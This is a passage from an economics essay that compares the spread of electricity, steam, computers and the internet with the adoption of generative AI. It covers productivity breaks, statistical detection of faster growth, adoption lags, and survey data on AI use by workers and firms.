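Part of this steadiness comes from the scale of the chart. At 2% a year, output per person multiplies almost twentyfold in 150 years. If a technology raised growth to 3% for a decade, output would end up about 10% higher than otherwise. On a logarithmic chart of the whole period, the line would rise by only about one-thirtieth of the chart's height. Electricity or computers could have had this effect more than once without visibly bending the line, particularly if growth from older sources was slowing at the same time.

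Output per person also combines output per hour and hours worked per person, which moved in opposite directions for long periods. Robert Gordon separates them in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014). Output per hour grew by about 2.4% a year from 1891 to 1972, 1.4% from then until 1996, 2.5% until 2004 and 1.3% after that. In the first period, shorter working weeks kept output per person from rising as fast as output per hour. From the 1970s, more women took paid jobs, which raised hours per person and concealed much of the slowdown in output per hour.

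Gordon attributes the long first period to a group of late nineteenth-century inventions, including electricity and the internal combustion engine. He regards the computer boom of 1996 to 2004 as much shorter and weaker. Kishtainy notes that Gordon also stresses how much electric lighting and running water changed daily life. In this account, the great inventions changed productivity growth for decades at a time but not permanently.

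In *Productivity Trends in Advanced Countries between 1890 and 2012*, a 2016 study of 13 countries, Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat identified a big productivity wave after the inventions of the second industrial revolution, such as electricity, and a smaller one after information technology. The big wave reached the United States between the world wars and other countries after 1945. The delay supports a technological explanation, because a purely American boom would not have recurred elsewhere a generation later. But Europe was also rebuilding after a war and copying American methods, so new technology was not the only cause. The study also found breaks after wars, financial crises, oil shocks and major policy changes.

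Productivity growth has therefore had breaks within the modern epoch, several of them downward. The upward breaks show that a general-purpose technology can speed up growth for a generation. None of them was followed by a permanently higher growth rate, so they are closer to large level effects than to the change England went through.

### Tests for long waves

If rises and falls of this kind came at regular intervals, they would support the theory of long waves. The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev proposed such waves in the 1920s, based mainly on prices and interest rates, and dated the first two to 1790–1849 and 1850–1896. Later researchers looked for them in output, and in 2010 Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel reported that spectral analysis, which breaks a series into cycles of different lengths, showed a wave of about 50 years in world output growth.

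This evidence is weak because the record is short. Reasonably good annual figures for world output begin in about 1870, so they cover fewer than three complete waves, and much of the movement in them comes from two world wars and a depression. Smoothing the data to remove short cycles can also create false long ones. In 1927 the statistician Eugen Slutsky showed that a moving average of random numbers produces what look like business cycles. Most economists do not accept that regular long waves in output exist.

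The other approach is to count innovations. If major inventions come in clusters, they could drive long surges of the kind Perez describes even without a regular cycle in output. In *Breaking the Waves* (2003), Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested for clusters by comparing earlier writers' lists of basic innovations with a Poisson process, the pattern that appears when events occur independently. A Poisson process also produces busy and quiet decades, much as a fair coin produces runs of heads.

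Silverberg and Verspagen found that the innovations were somewhat more bunched than this process allows, but they found no support for stricter forms of clustering, including regular waves. They concluded that supporters of innovation-driven long waves had claimed more than the evidence supports. The data also depend on someone's judgement of which innovations were basic, and a historian who already believes in waves may be more likely to remember inventions that fit.

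*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), by Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues, compares the wording of American patents since 1840 instead of using lists of this kind. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that it introduced something other inventors took up. The highest-scoring patents were especially common in the 1870s, in the 1920s and early 1930s, and from the mid-1980s onwards.

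These peaks come roughly 50 and 60 years apart, and each falls within one of Perez's last three revolutions. This is better evidence for clusters of invention than the older lists offered. But three peaks give only two intervals, too few to show that anything makes them recur, and the steam and railway revolution of the 1830s began before the data start. The method also needs to compare patents with later ones, so it cannot reliably score the newest.

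Growth in AI patents does show breaks. Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, divided patents from 1980 to 2019 into AI, traditional robots and robots with built-in AI. Most of the breaks they found came after 2010, and patents for robots with built-in AI rose especially quickly. The data end before the spread of chatbots, and the surge in Chinese patents also reflects state support for AI. Growth in patents shows that inventors and governments put more effort into a field. But research effort can rise sharply while progress stays steady, as Jones's figures for computer chips showed, so a break in patenting need not lead to a break in output.

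### How many years it takes to detect faster growth

Anyone hoping to find a break caused by AI has to wait for enough data. The simplest calculation treats each year's growth as an independent draw around an average and compares the new average with a known old one:

n = (2.8 × σ / d)²

Here n is the number of years needed, σ is the standard deviation of annual growth and d is the lasting rise in growth, with σ and d in percentage points. The 2.8 follows from two common requirements for the test, a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its power).

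Annual American growth has had a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points since the Second World War. With that much variation, detecting a 1-point rise in average growth takes (2.8 × 2)², or about 31, years.

| Lasting rise in growth | Years needed if growth varies by 2 points | Years needed if growth varies by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 125 | 71 |
| 1 point | 31 | 18 |
| 2 points | 8 | 4 |
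| 3 points | 3 to 4 | 2 |
| 8 points | within 1 | within 1 |

On Jones and Tonetti's projected path, growth rises by half a point to reach 2.5% by 2075. Output statistics could hardly confirm a rise that small this century. Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5%, a rise of 2 to 3 points, which would stand out within a decade. Growth of 10% would be obvious almost at once, though a single year of it might be a recovery from a recession.

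The level effect calculated earlier adds 0.9 percentage points to growth for 20 years. Detecting it would take about 39 years assuming the larger variation in growth, and about 22 years assuming the smaller. In both cases, the extra growth would probably end before the test could detect it.

The calculation also assumes that growth rises suddenly, on a date the researcher knows, and that the old average is known exactly. A rise that was gradual, or whose date the researcher had to search for, would take longer to detect. If the old average is estimated from the previous 150 years, the time needed to detect a 1-point rise grows from 31 years to 40. If only the last 50 years are a fair comparison, it grows to 84.

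The assumption that years are independent matters just as much. Good years tend to follow good years within a boom, and even a correlation of 0.2 between one year's growth and the next would lengthen the wait to about 47 years. But if output always returns to a fixed trend, recoveries cancel recessions and a change in slope can be detected much sooner. If output varied by 2% around a straight line, with each year's deviation independent of the last, a 1-point change in slope would take about eight years to detect.

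With the yearly surprises of 5.5% in Crafts and Mills's English estimates, the simple formula implies that detecting the break of 1822 would take about four centuries of data. Crafts and Mills detect it with 91 years of data after the break, because in their model output soon recovers from bad years. When they used a more flexible smoothing method, which does not assume fixed trend lines, none of the changes in growth was statistically significant, and even nineteenth-century growth was not clearly different from zero. How strong the evidence is for the best-known break in economic history therefore depends partly on assuming that growth follows straight lines between breaks.

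Combining output with wages and consumer spending, which should also rise when productivity grows faster, can avoid some of the delay. But the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, quoted by Fortune (2026), warns that it is "difficult in real-time" to tell whether a long period of high growth has begun. In the early 1990s, computers were widely used but the productivity figures were still poor, only a few years before the boom that Gordon dates to 1996.

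### Two starting points for a forecast

While the data remain inconclusive, forecasts depend heavily on starting beliefs, or priors. Halperin thinks expectations about future growth depend on which of two priors a forecaster chooses. One is based on the last 150 years of steady American growth, and the other on all of human history, in which the time world output takes to double has fallen from about 100,000 years to a few decades.

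The first record measures output per person in a single leading country. It is much more accurate than the second, but it contains no change of epoch. The second measures total world output, whose long acceleration came largely from faster population growth. It includes the beginnings of farming and industry, but it relies on the early figures that Garfinkel questioned.

The choice of which period of history to start from matters for longer when the change in growth is smaller. Suppose one forecaster starts from the last 150 years and gives a 5% chance that growth has risen to 3%, while another starts from the whole of history and gives a 50% chance. If growth really has risen to 3%, and varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, the first forecaster will need about 24 years of data to reach 50%. By then the second will be at 95%. If the question were instead whether growth had jumped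 to 10%, one or two years at that rate would convince them both.

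## How electricity, computers and the internet spread

Output figures may take decades to show whether AI has changed the growth rate, but decades of data already show how long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity, what delayed them, and how long the gains lasted. The best-documented example is the electrification of American factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on when they predict that AI will spread slowly.

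### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical nineteenth-century factory, where a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machinery. The engine or wheel turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts kept turning all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Belts also ran between floors through holes that let fire spread.

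Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. They began by putting a motor where the steam engine had been. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, brought in power from a dam upriver and used one motor to turn the old shafts for 1,200 looms, leaving the factory floor unchanged.

In the 1890s some owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This "group drive" let them shut down one department while another worked late, and put departments in separate wings that a long shaft could not easily reach. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting.

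The last step, "unit drive", gave each machine its own motor. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because every motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load. But it removed the overhead shafts, so owners could light the floor properly, run cranes anywhere in the building, and arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. Factories could spread out on a single storey, with lighter walls and roofs. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

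The table gives Devine's figures for the share of factory machinery, by horsepower, that ran on electric motors.

| Year | Share driven by electric motors | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | motors turning long shafts, some group drive |
| 1909 | about 25% | group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | unit drive in most new installations |

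The electric share doubled between 1909 and 1919, but productivity barely rose. Output grew by 41% in that decade, while hours of work grew by 25% and capital by 71%. In the next decade, output grew by 64% with 5% fewer hours and only 8% more capital.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, calculate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. They use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that works like yeast, raising the whole loaf, and growth that comes up in scattered places like mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s looked like yeast, as one would expect if the cause was a technology that nearly every factory used.

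### Why electrification took forty years

Early on, the price of power was a serious obstacle to the spread of electric motors. A small workshop could often buy electricity for less than the cost of running a small steam engine, and some early supporters hoped that motors would revive small craft shops. A large factory usually did better with steam. Wengenroth (1993) points out in *How They Won the Market* that motors could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established, so their makers had to offer something steam could not. After inflation, the price that utilities charged fell substantially only from about 1914 to 1917, once they had built large steam turbines and connected local networks. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, but ten years later they bought the power for 57% of it.

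Even when electricity was cheap, fuel savings gave factory owners little reason to switch. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of a factory's coal, but energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works wanted the extra output, and said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

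Old factories caused a different kind of delay. Suppose an existing steam-powered plant can make a batch of goods for $90. A new electric plant would make the batch for $75, plus $20 towards the building and machines, for a total of $95. The owner of the steam plant does better to keep it, because it is already paid for. A firm without a factory must pay the $20 either way, so steam would cost it $110 and electricity $95. Devine reports that utilities sold power for machinery most easily to firms putting up new buildings. David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to factory owners' unwillingness to replace plants that still worked.

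Reorganisation took time as well. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products for individual motors, but a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Engineers still defended group drive in 1926. To help manufacturers realise the gains, the Detroit Edison Company began lending them motors in 1905, with free engineering advice on how to use them.

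David and Wright don't estimate each cause's share, but the timing gives a rough idea. Expensive or unavailable power mattered most before about 1914. Old buildings and machinery slowed the switch to electric motors throughout, especially once the motors were good enough. The need to reorganise best explains why productivity grew so little between 1909 and 1919, when motors were replacing steam engines fastest, although the war also disrupted industry. The last two causes overlap, because moving from a four-storey mill full of shafts to a single-storey production line meant abandoning the mill.

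Learning to use electric power did not always take forty years. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, later than the big American networks, yet by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Britain could copy methods that Americans had already worked out, so much of the American delay came from going first. But the British gains were smaller, with productivity growth in manufacturing rising from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937.

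David and Wright attribute part of the difference to changes in the American labour market that had little to do with electricity, so the electric motor cannot account for all of the surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use each worker better, and high schools were producing recruits who could learn new routines.

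### Steam and the arithmetic of small sectors

Steam took even longer to affect the economy, mostly for other reasons. A technology's effect on growth depends on how much of the economy uses it:

contribution to growth = share of the economy affected × productivity growth in that share

If 2% of an economy uses steam and becomes 5% more productive each year, total growth rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Britain's steam engines had a total of about 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and about two million by 1870.

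Crafts (2004, *Steam as a general purpose technology*) used a fuller version of this accounting and dated steam's productivity gains to after 1830. Steam added a few hundredths of a percentage point to annual productivity growth at the start of the nineteenth century and perhaps 0.3 to 0.4 points at its peak, about a hundred years after James Watt's improved engine of 1769.

The engine itself was the main obstacle to the spread of steam power. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using far from a mine or outside a few industries, and steam realised its potential only when high-pressure engines spread after 1850. Factory layout mattered much less. Devine notes that owners who changed from water to steam kept the same shafts and belts, and needed far less redesign than electricity later required. A long delay can therefore mean that a technology is not yet good enough or that its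 users have not yet reorganised. Better engineering can fix the first problem but may not fix the second.

### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Kishtainy). American output per hour was growing slowly at the time, in a slowdown that Gordon dates from 1972 to 1996.

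The economic historian Paul David answered with the history of the dynamo. In 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric light had reached about 3% of American homes and motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery, according to his 1990 essay as quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. An economist then could have made Solow's remark about electricity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, David treated both machines as "general purpose engines" around which a whole way of producing things gradually takes shape.

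Computers and other office machines provided about 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and about 14% in 1990. David and Wright judged that computers had spread through the economy by the late 1980s about as far as electricity had spread through manufacturing by the start of the twentieth century.

Crafts (2001) thought there was less of a puzzle to explain. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* applied one method to steam in Britain from 1780 to 1860, electricity in the United States from 1899 to 1929, and information and communications technology in the United States from 1974 to 2000. It found that computing's contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995. On this reading, computers were adding a lot to growth by historical standards while other sources of growth faded, and Solow's contemporaries had expected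 too much too soon.

The surge began in the mid-1990s and lasted until 2004. In 2000, the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the initial acceleration. Some of this came from the computer industry, where chips were improving very quickly, and some came from firms that had reorganised, such as large retailers that ran their warehouses and deliveries around computerised stock records.

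The faster growth was short-lived. By Gordon's figures, eight years at an extra 1.1 percentage points a year left output per hour roughly 9% higher than it would have been, which is a respectable gain. Growth slowed outside the United States too. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, finds that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia, it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%.

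The parallel with the dynamo correctly suggested that a surge would come, but it was a poor guide to when the surge would start and how long it would last. If the late 1980s corresponded to 1900, the equivalent of the 1920s should have begun in about 2007. The surge actually began a decade earlier and was over by 2007. In 1999, David and Wright had warned against using the parallel this way. They thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge must follow or what shape it would take.

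### Investment that the statistics miss

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggest that part of the delay is only apparent and comes from how economies are measured. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and develop new products. This work is an investment, since it costs money now and brings returns later, but national accounts include the wages of the people doing it and leave out much of what they build.

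In a simple example, a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. It buys a new technology, and five of the workers spend four years redesigning the firm's procedures instead of making goods. This redesign work is worth five units a year. Each unit of it raises the firm's output by 0.2 units in every later year.

| Year | Redesign work (unmeasured) | Gain from earlier redesign | Measured output | True output |
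|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 96 | 101 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 97 | 102 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 98 | 103 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 104 | 104 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 104 | 104 |

The number of workers is constant, so output per worker rises and falls with output. Measured productivity falls by 5% in the first year, is still below its starting point in the fourth, and rises by 6% in the fifth. True output per worker rises steadily by about 1% a year from year 2 to year 5, then stops rising. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

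Once the redesign is finished, the statistics err in the opposite direction. The same workers produce four extra units, which are the return on 20 units of earlier work that nobody counted, but in the statistics they look like pure technical progress. A surge at the end of a J-curve therefore exaggerates how fast technology is improving at that moment, just as the earlier dip understated it.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official level. They could not observe this investment, so they inferred it from share prices. If investors value firms at much more than the assets on their books, and the gap is larger at firms with more computers, the gap may be the value of what those firms have built around the computers. It may also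 reflect market power, which raises a firm's value without making it more productive.

Electrification only partly fits the curve. Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919 and then recovered strongly, which looks like a J. But more than half of the fall came before 1899, when electric motors drove less than 5% of machinery, so preparing for electricity cannot have been the main cause of the fall.

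The J-curve is also little help in predicting, during a dip, whether a surge will follow. A firm whose redesign will eventually fail has the same accounts in year 1 as the firm in the table. We would see weak productivity during the spread of a new technology whether a surge were coming or the money were being wasted.

### The internet and the shortening of lags

The internet reached people much faster than electricity had. The table shows how many years each technology took to reach half of American households, from US Census Bureau figures. It also shows the average time each took to reach a country, from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization.

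| Technology | Commercial start in the US | Half of US households | Years taken | Average lag from invention to adoption by a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | about 1925 | 43 | 49 years |
| Personal computer | 1977 | 2000 | 23 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1989 | 2001 | 12 | 6 years |

Households could adopt the internet quickly because they already had most of what it needed. The first dial-up services ran over existing telephone lines to computers that many families had bought for other reasons. Electricity, by contrast, needed a new network of power stations and wires, and then new wiring inside each house.

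The internet probably contributed to the productivity boom of 1996 to 2004, when businesses were going online, but economists cannot easily separate its effect from that of the computers connected to it. After 2004, productivity growth fell from 2.5% to 1.3% a year, even as broadband, smartphones and online services spread. Many of these services are free, so output statistics largely miss their value to users. To account for the whole slowdown, however, the missing value would have had to reach about 13% of measured output by 2014. Search engines and social media are unlikely to have added that much, though they may explain part of the slowdown.

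Adoption lags began falling long before the internet. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries took up 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones. They inferred most of the starting dates from the shape of the curve showing a country's use of a technology over time. Use grows fastest soon after a technology arrives and then slows, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started recently.

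Countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35 years. The published version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2010), puts the average at 45. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

They found that a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention. This delay shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before digital technology or the post-war growth in trade. A technology that spread faster than the internet would continue a two-century-old pattern, so its speed alone would not mark a new epoch.

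Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Their newest examples make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. They measure the lag for fourth-generation mobile networks from the commercial launch in 2009 and get two years. For solar power, they measure from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell, and get 56 years, longer than for electricity itself. The mobile figures also count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. The averages leave out countries that have not yet adopted a technology, which further shortens the lags for recent ones. Even allowing for these problems, lags declined over the long run from railways to personal computers, but solar power shows that a recent invention can still take half a century to be adopted.

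Countries also differ in how much they use a technology once it arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling behind in how much they used them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries typically differ about five times as much in their use of a technology as in their income per person. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as rich countries, although newer mobile networks are an exception.

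The United States had electric motors in its factories in 1883, but its productivity surge began 36 years later. Adoption lags measure the time before a technology arrives, not the delay between its arrival and the productivity gains, so they don't show whether firms now reorganise faster than they did in 1900.

### What the growth record shows

These histories all cover technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries, and famous essays compare computers with successes such as electricity rather than failures such as the airship. Suppose that ten technologies disappoint for their first 20 years and that three of them go on to transform the economy. A historian who studies only those three will see success follow disappointment every time, but someone watching a new technology disappoint would be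 right to estimate its chance of success at three in ten. The histories are good evidence that a technology can disappoint early and still bring gains later, but they give no evidence that early disappointment makes those gains more likely.

The cases are also very few and not independent, since computers need electricity and the internet needs computers. The delays had different causes, so averaging them into a standard waiting time of 40 or 50 years would be a mistake.

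| Technology | Wait for the main gains | Main causes of the wait | Size of the gains | On the growth record alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | about 100 years from Watt's engine | inefficient engines, few users | 0.3 to 0.4 points a year at the peak | trend |
| Electricity in US factories | 36 years from the first motors | price, old plant, reorganisation | factory productivity growth up from under 1% to over 5% a year for a decade | trend, with a large level effect |
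| Computers in the US | about 45 years from the first commercial machines | small share of the economy, reorganisation | about 1.1 points a year for eight years | trend, with a smaller level effect |
| Internet in the US | a few years at most | little delay | no separate gain visible | trend |

Electricity comes closest to starting a new epoch. Productivity growth in American manufacturing dropped to about 2% a year between 1929 and 1937, but this was still more than double the rate before the surge of the 1920s. David and Wright think the 1920s launched an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. It became clear only when growth slowed after 1972 that electricity had raised the level of productivity over half a century, without permanently raising its growth rate.

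Steam scores lowest of the three older technologies, although most people associate it with the last change of epoch. Crafts and Mills date the pickup in the growth of British output per person to 1822, before steam had contributed much. Spinning, iron-making, farming and transport were improving at the same time, and many of these improvements relied on water, horses or human labour. An epoch can begin while its best-known machine is still a minor part of the economy, so a small measured effect from one technology does not show that the wider economy is not changing.

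## Whether AI is spreading like earlier technologies

Within four years of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, most working-age Americans were using generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Personal computers and the internet took much longer to reach that many people. But Americans use generative AI for only about a twentieth of their working hours, and few firms have reorganised around it. How fast AI seems to be spreading therefore depends on whether we count the people who use it, the hours they use it, the firms that use it or the firms that have changed because of it.

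### How many people use it

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. Their post *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (St. Louis Fed, 2025) reports that 54.6% used it almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Three years after launch, adoption was 19.7% for personal computers and 30.1% for the internet, according to figures reported by IEMLabs.

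These comparisons count from each technology's first mass-market product. The count for AI could instead start in 2020, when OpenAI offered an earlier language model, GPT-3, to developers. That adds more than two years, but AI still reached half of adults in about five years. The internet took 12 years from its commercial start to reach half of American households.

AI's lead was smaller at work. In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that workers were adopting it about as fast as they had adopted the personal computer. By August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes their results, reported that AI had reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers had taken.

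The table combines the tracker's latest figures with earlier ones from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

| Survey | Adults who use it | Workers who use it for work | Share of work hours spent with it | Share of work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 45% | 33% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| May 2026 | 62% | 45% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
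| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

AI use at work fell by 4.5 percentage points between May and August 2026. Each survey covers roughly 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large, though summer holidays may explain some of it. Comparing August with August avoids this seasonal effect, and shows that use among all adults rose by 10 points in the year to August 2025 and by 6 in the year after. Use is therefore still growing, but more slowly.

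AI's fast uptake fits the two-century decline in adoption lags that Comin and Hobijn found. AI also required no new device or wiring in the home, which made it easier to adopt.

### How many hours they use it

In 1899, just under 5% of factory machinery ran on electric motors, which is close to the share of work hours spent with AI. The motors' share reached about 25% ten years later. If AI's share kept growing at the proportional rate of the past two years, it would reach 25% in about six years counting from the May survey, or twelve counting from August. The ten years that electric motors took fall within that range. However, the two shares are measured in different units, hours and horsepower, and the estimate for AI doubles between surveys only three months apart.

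Other surveys found different levels of AI use. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census Bureau data from August 2026 in which about 55% of workers said they used AI on the job. Only about 10% of workers use AI at work every day, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of a Federal Reserve staff paper. But frequent use in general may be rising fast. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

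Bick, Blandin and Deming also asked workers which parts of their jobs they use AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. But when they looked at single tasks, such as preparing a research report or driving a truck, fewer than 3% had a majority of workers using AI. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses it, people use it for different things.

The tasks in a job only partly predict whether people use AI for it. Medical secretaries handle text all day, and a common measure of AI exposure predicts that 61% of them would use AI. Only 16.8% do, perhaps because patients' records are private. About half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, roughly twice the predicted share. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will take time to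 learn what AI is good for. It also suggests that people will come to use AI for more of their tasks even if the technology stops improving.

The hours people spend using AI were a reasonable measure of its work when it mostly answered questions, but they will increasingly understate that work as agents take on longer jobs. If someone spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works alone for ten hours, the survey records ten minutes.

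### How many firms use it

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a tenth to more than three-quarters, mainly because researchers ask different questions of different firms.

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and this change alone raised the share to about 18%.

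| What researchers counted | Share of firms | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Use in producing goods or services, past two weeks | about 10% | late 2025 |
| Use in any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% | early October 2026 |
| The same, firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | October 2026 |
| Payment for an AI product or service | more than half | September 2026 |
| Executives reporting that their firm uses AI | 69% | early 2026 |

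The 24.6% figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The figure for large firms comes from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The payments figure comes from the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses records from Ramp, a business payment card provider whose customers may not be typical. The survey of executives comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) and covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

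Weighting firms by their number of workers can also double the measured adoption rate. In a hypothetical economy, 90 small firms have 5 workers each and 10 large firms have 200 each. If 20% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones use AI, only 24% of firms use it, but those firms employ 53% of all workers. Both figures are correct, so advocates of fast or slow diffusion can each cite the one that supports their view.

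Growth within a single series is more informative. On the Census Bureau's broader question, AI use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months. Across the rich countries of the OECD, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). Adoption by firms is rising quickly from a low base, but it remains well behind adoption by individuals.

### Whether firms have reorganised

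No official survey records whether firms have rebuilt their work around AI, so the evidence is indirect. 金融界 reports that firms use AI mostly in a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance, and relatively little in research and development. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

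In an interview with the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, divides firms into three groups (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. His breakdown is an impression rather than a measurement, but it matches the early stage of electrification, when few owners had redesigned their factories.

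Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that American executives perceived larger gains from AI than their firms' figures showed. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If so, counting the workers a firm has replaced would miss much of what it gains from AI.

### How fast the price is falling

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. The number of transistors on a chip, the usual example of rapid progress, rose only about 1.4-fold a year. At these rates, over three years the cost would fall about 2,200-fold and the number of transistors would rise about 2.7-fold.

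Electricity, by contrast, stayed expensive for about three decades, which slowed the electrification of factories. Most AI users do not face that obstacle. If AI still takes decades to change the economy, the delay will have other causes, such as reorganisation, regulation or the limits of what AI can do.

When the price of reaching a given test score falls, the price of finished work can fall much less, because a person may still have to check it. Suppose a legal draft costs $1 of computing and $20 of a lawyer's time to check. After a 13-fold fall in the price of computing, the computing costs 8 cents and the whole job costs $20.08, about 4% less than before. The fall matters much more for work that a machine can check or that needs no checking.

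Posted prices can also be a poor guide to what customers pay. Soto, Thieu and Allen point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that a more capable model may cost more per token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies bill, but use fewer tokens to finish a task. Large customers also negotiate their own rates.

Meanwhile, the boom in data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and data storage, which AI relies on. American consumer prices for a group of goods that includes computers and audio and video equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for the previous three years. The cost of getting a given result from AI can still fall while the machines that run it become more expensive, because better software gets more out of each machine.

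### How much firms are investing

Railways, electricity and the internet all required large-scale construction before most of their benefits arrived. Britain's investment in railways peaked at nearly 7% of national income in 1847. American electric utilities invested roughly 1% of national output a year in the 1920s, not counting the motors that factories bought. Telecommunications companies invested a little over 1% around 2000.

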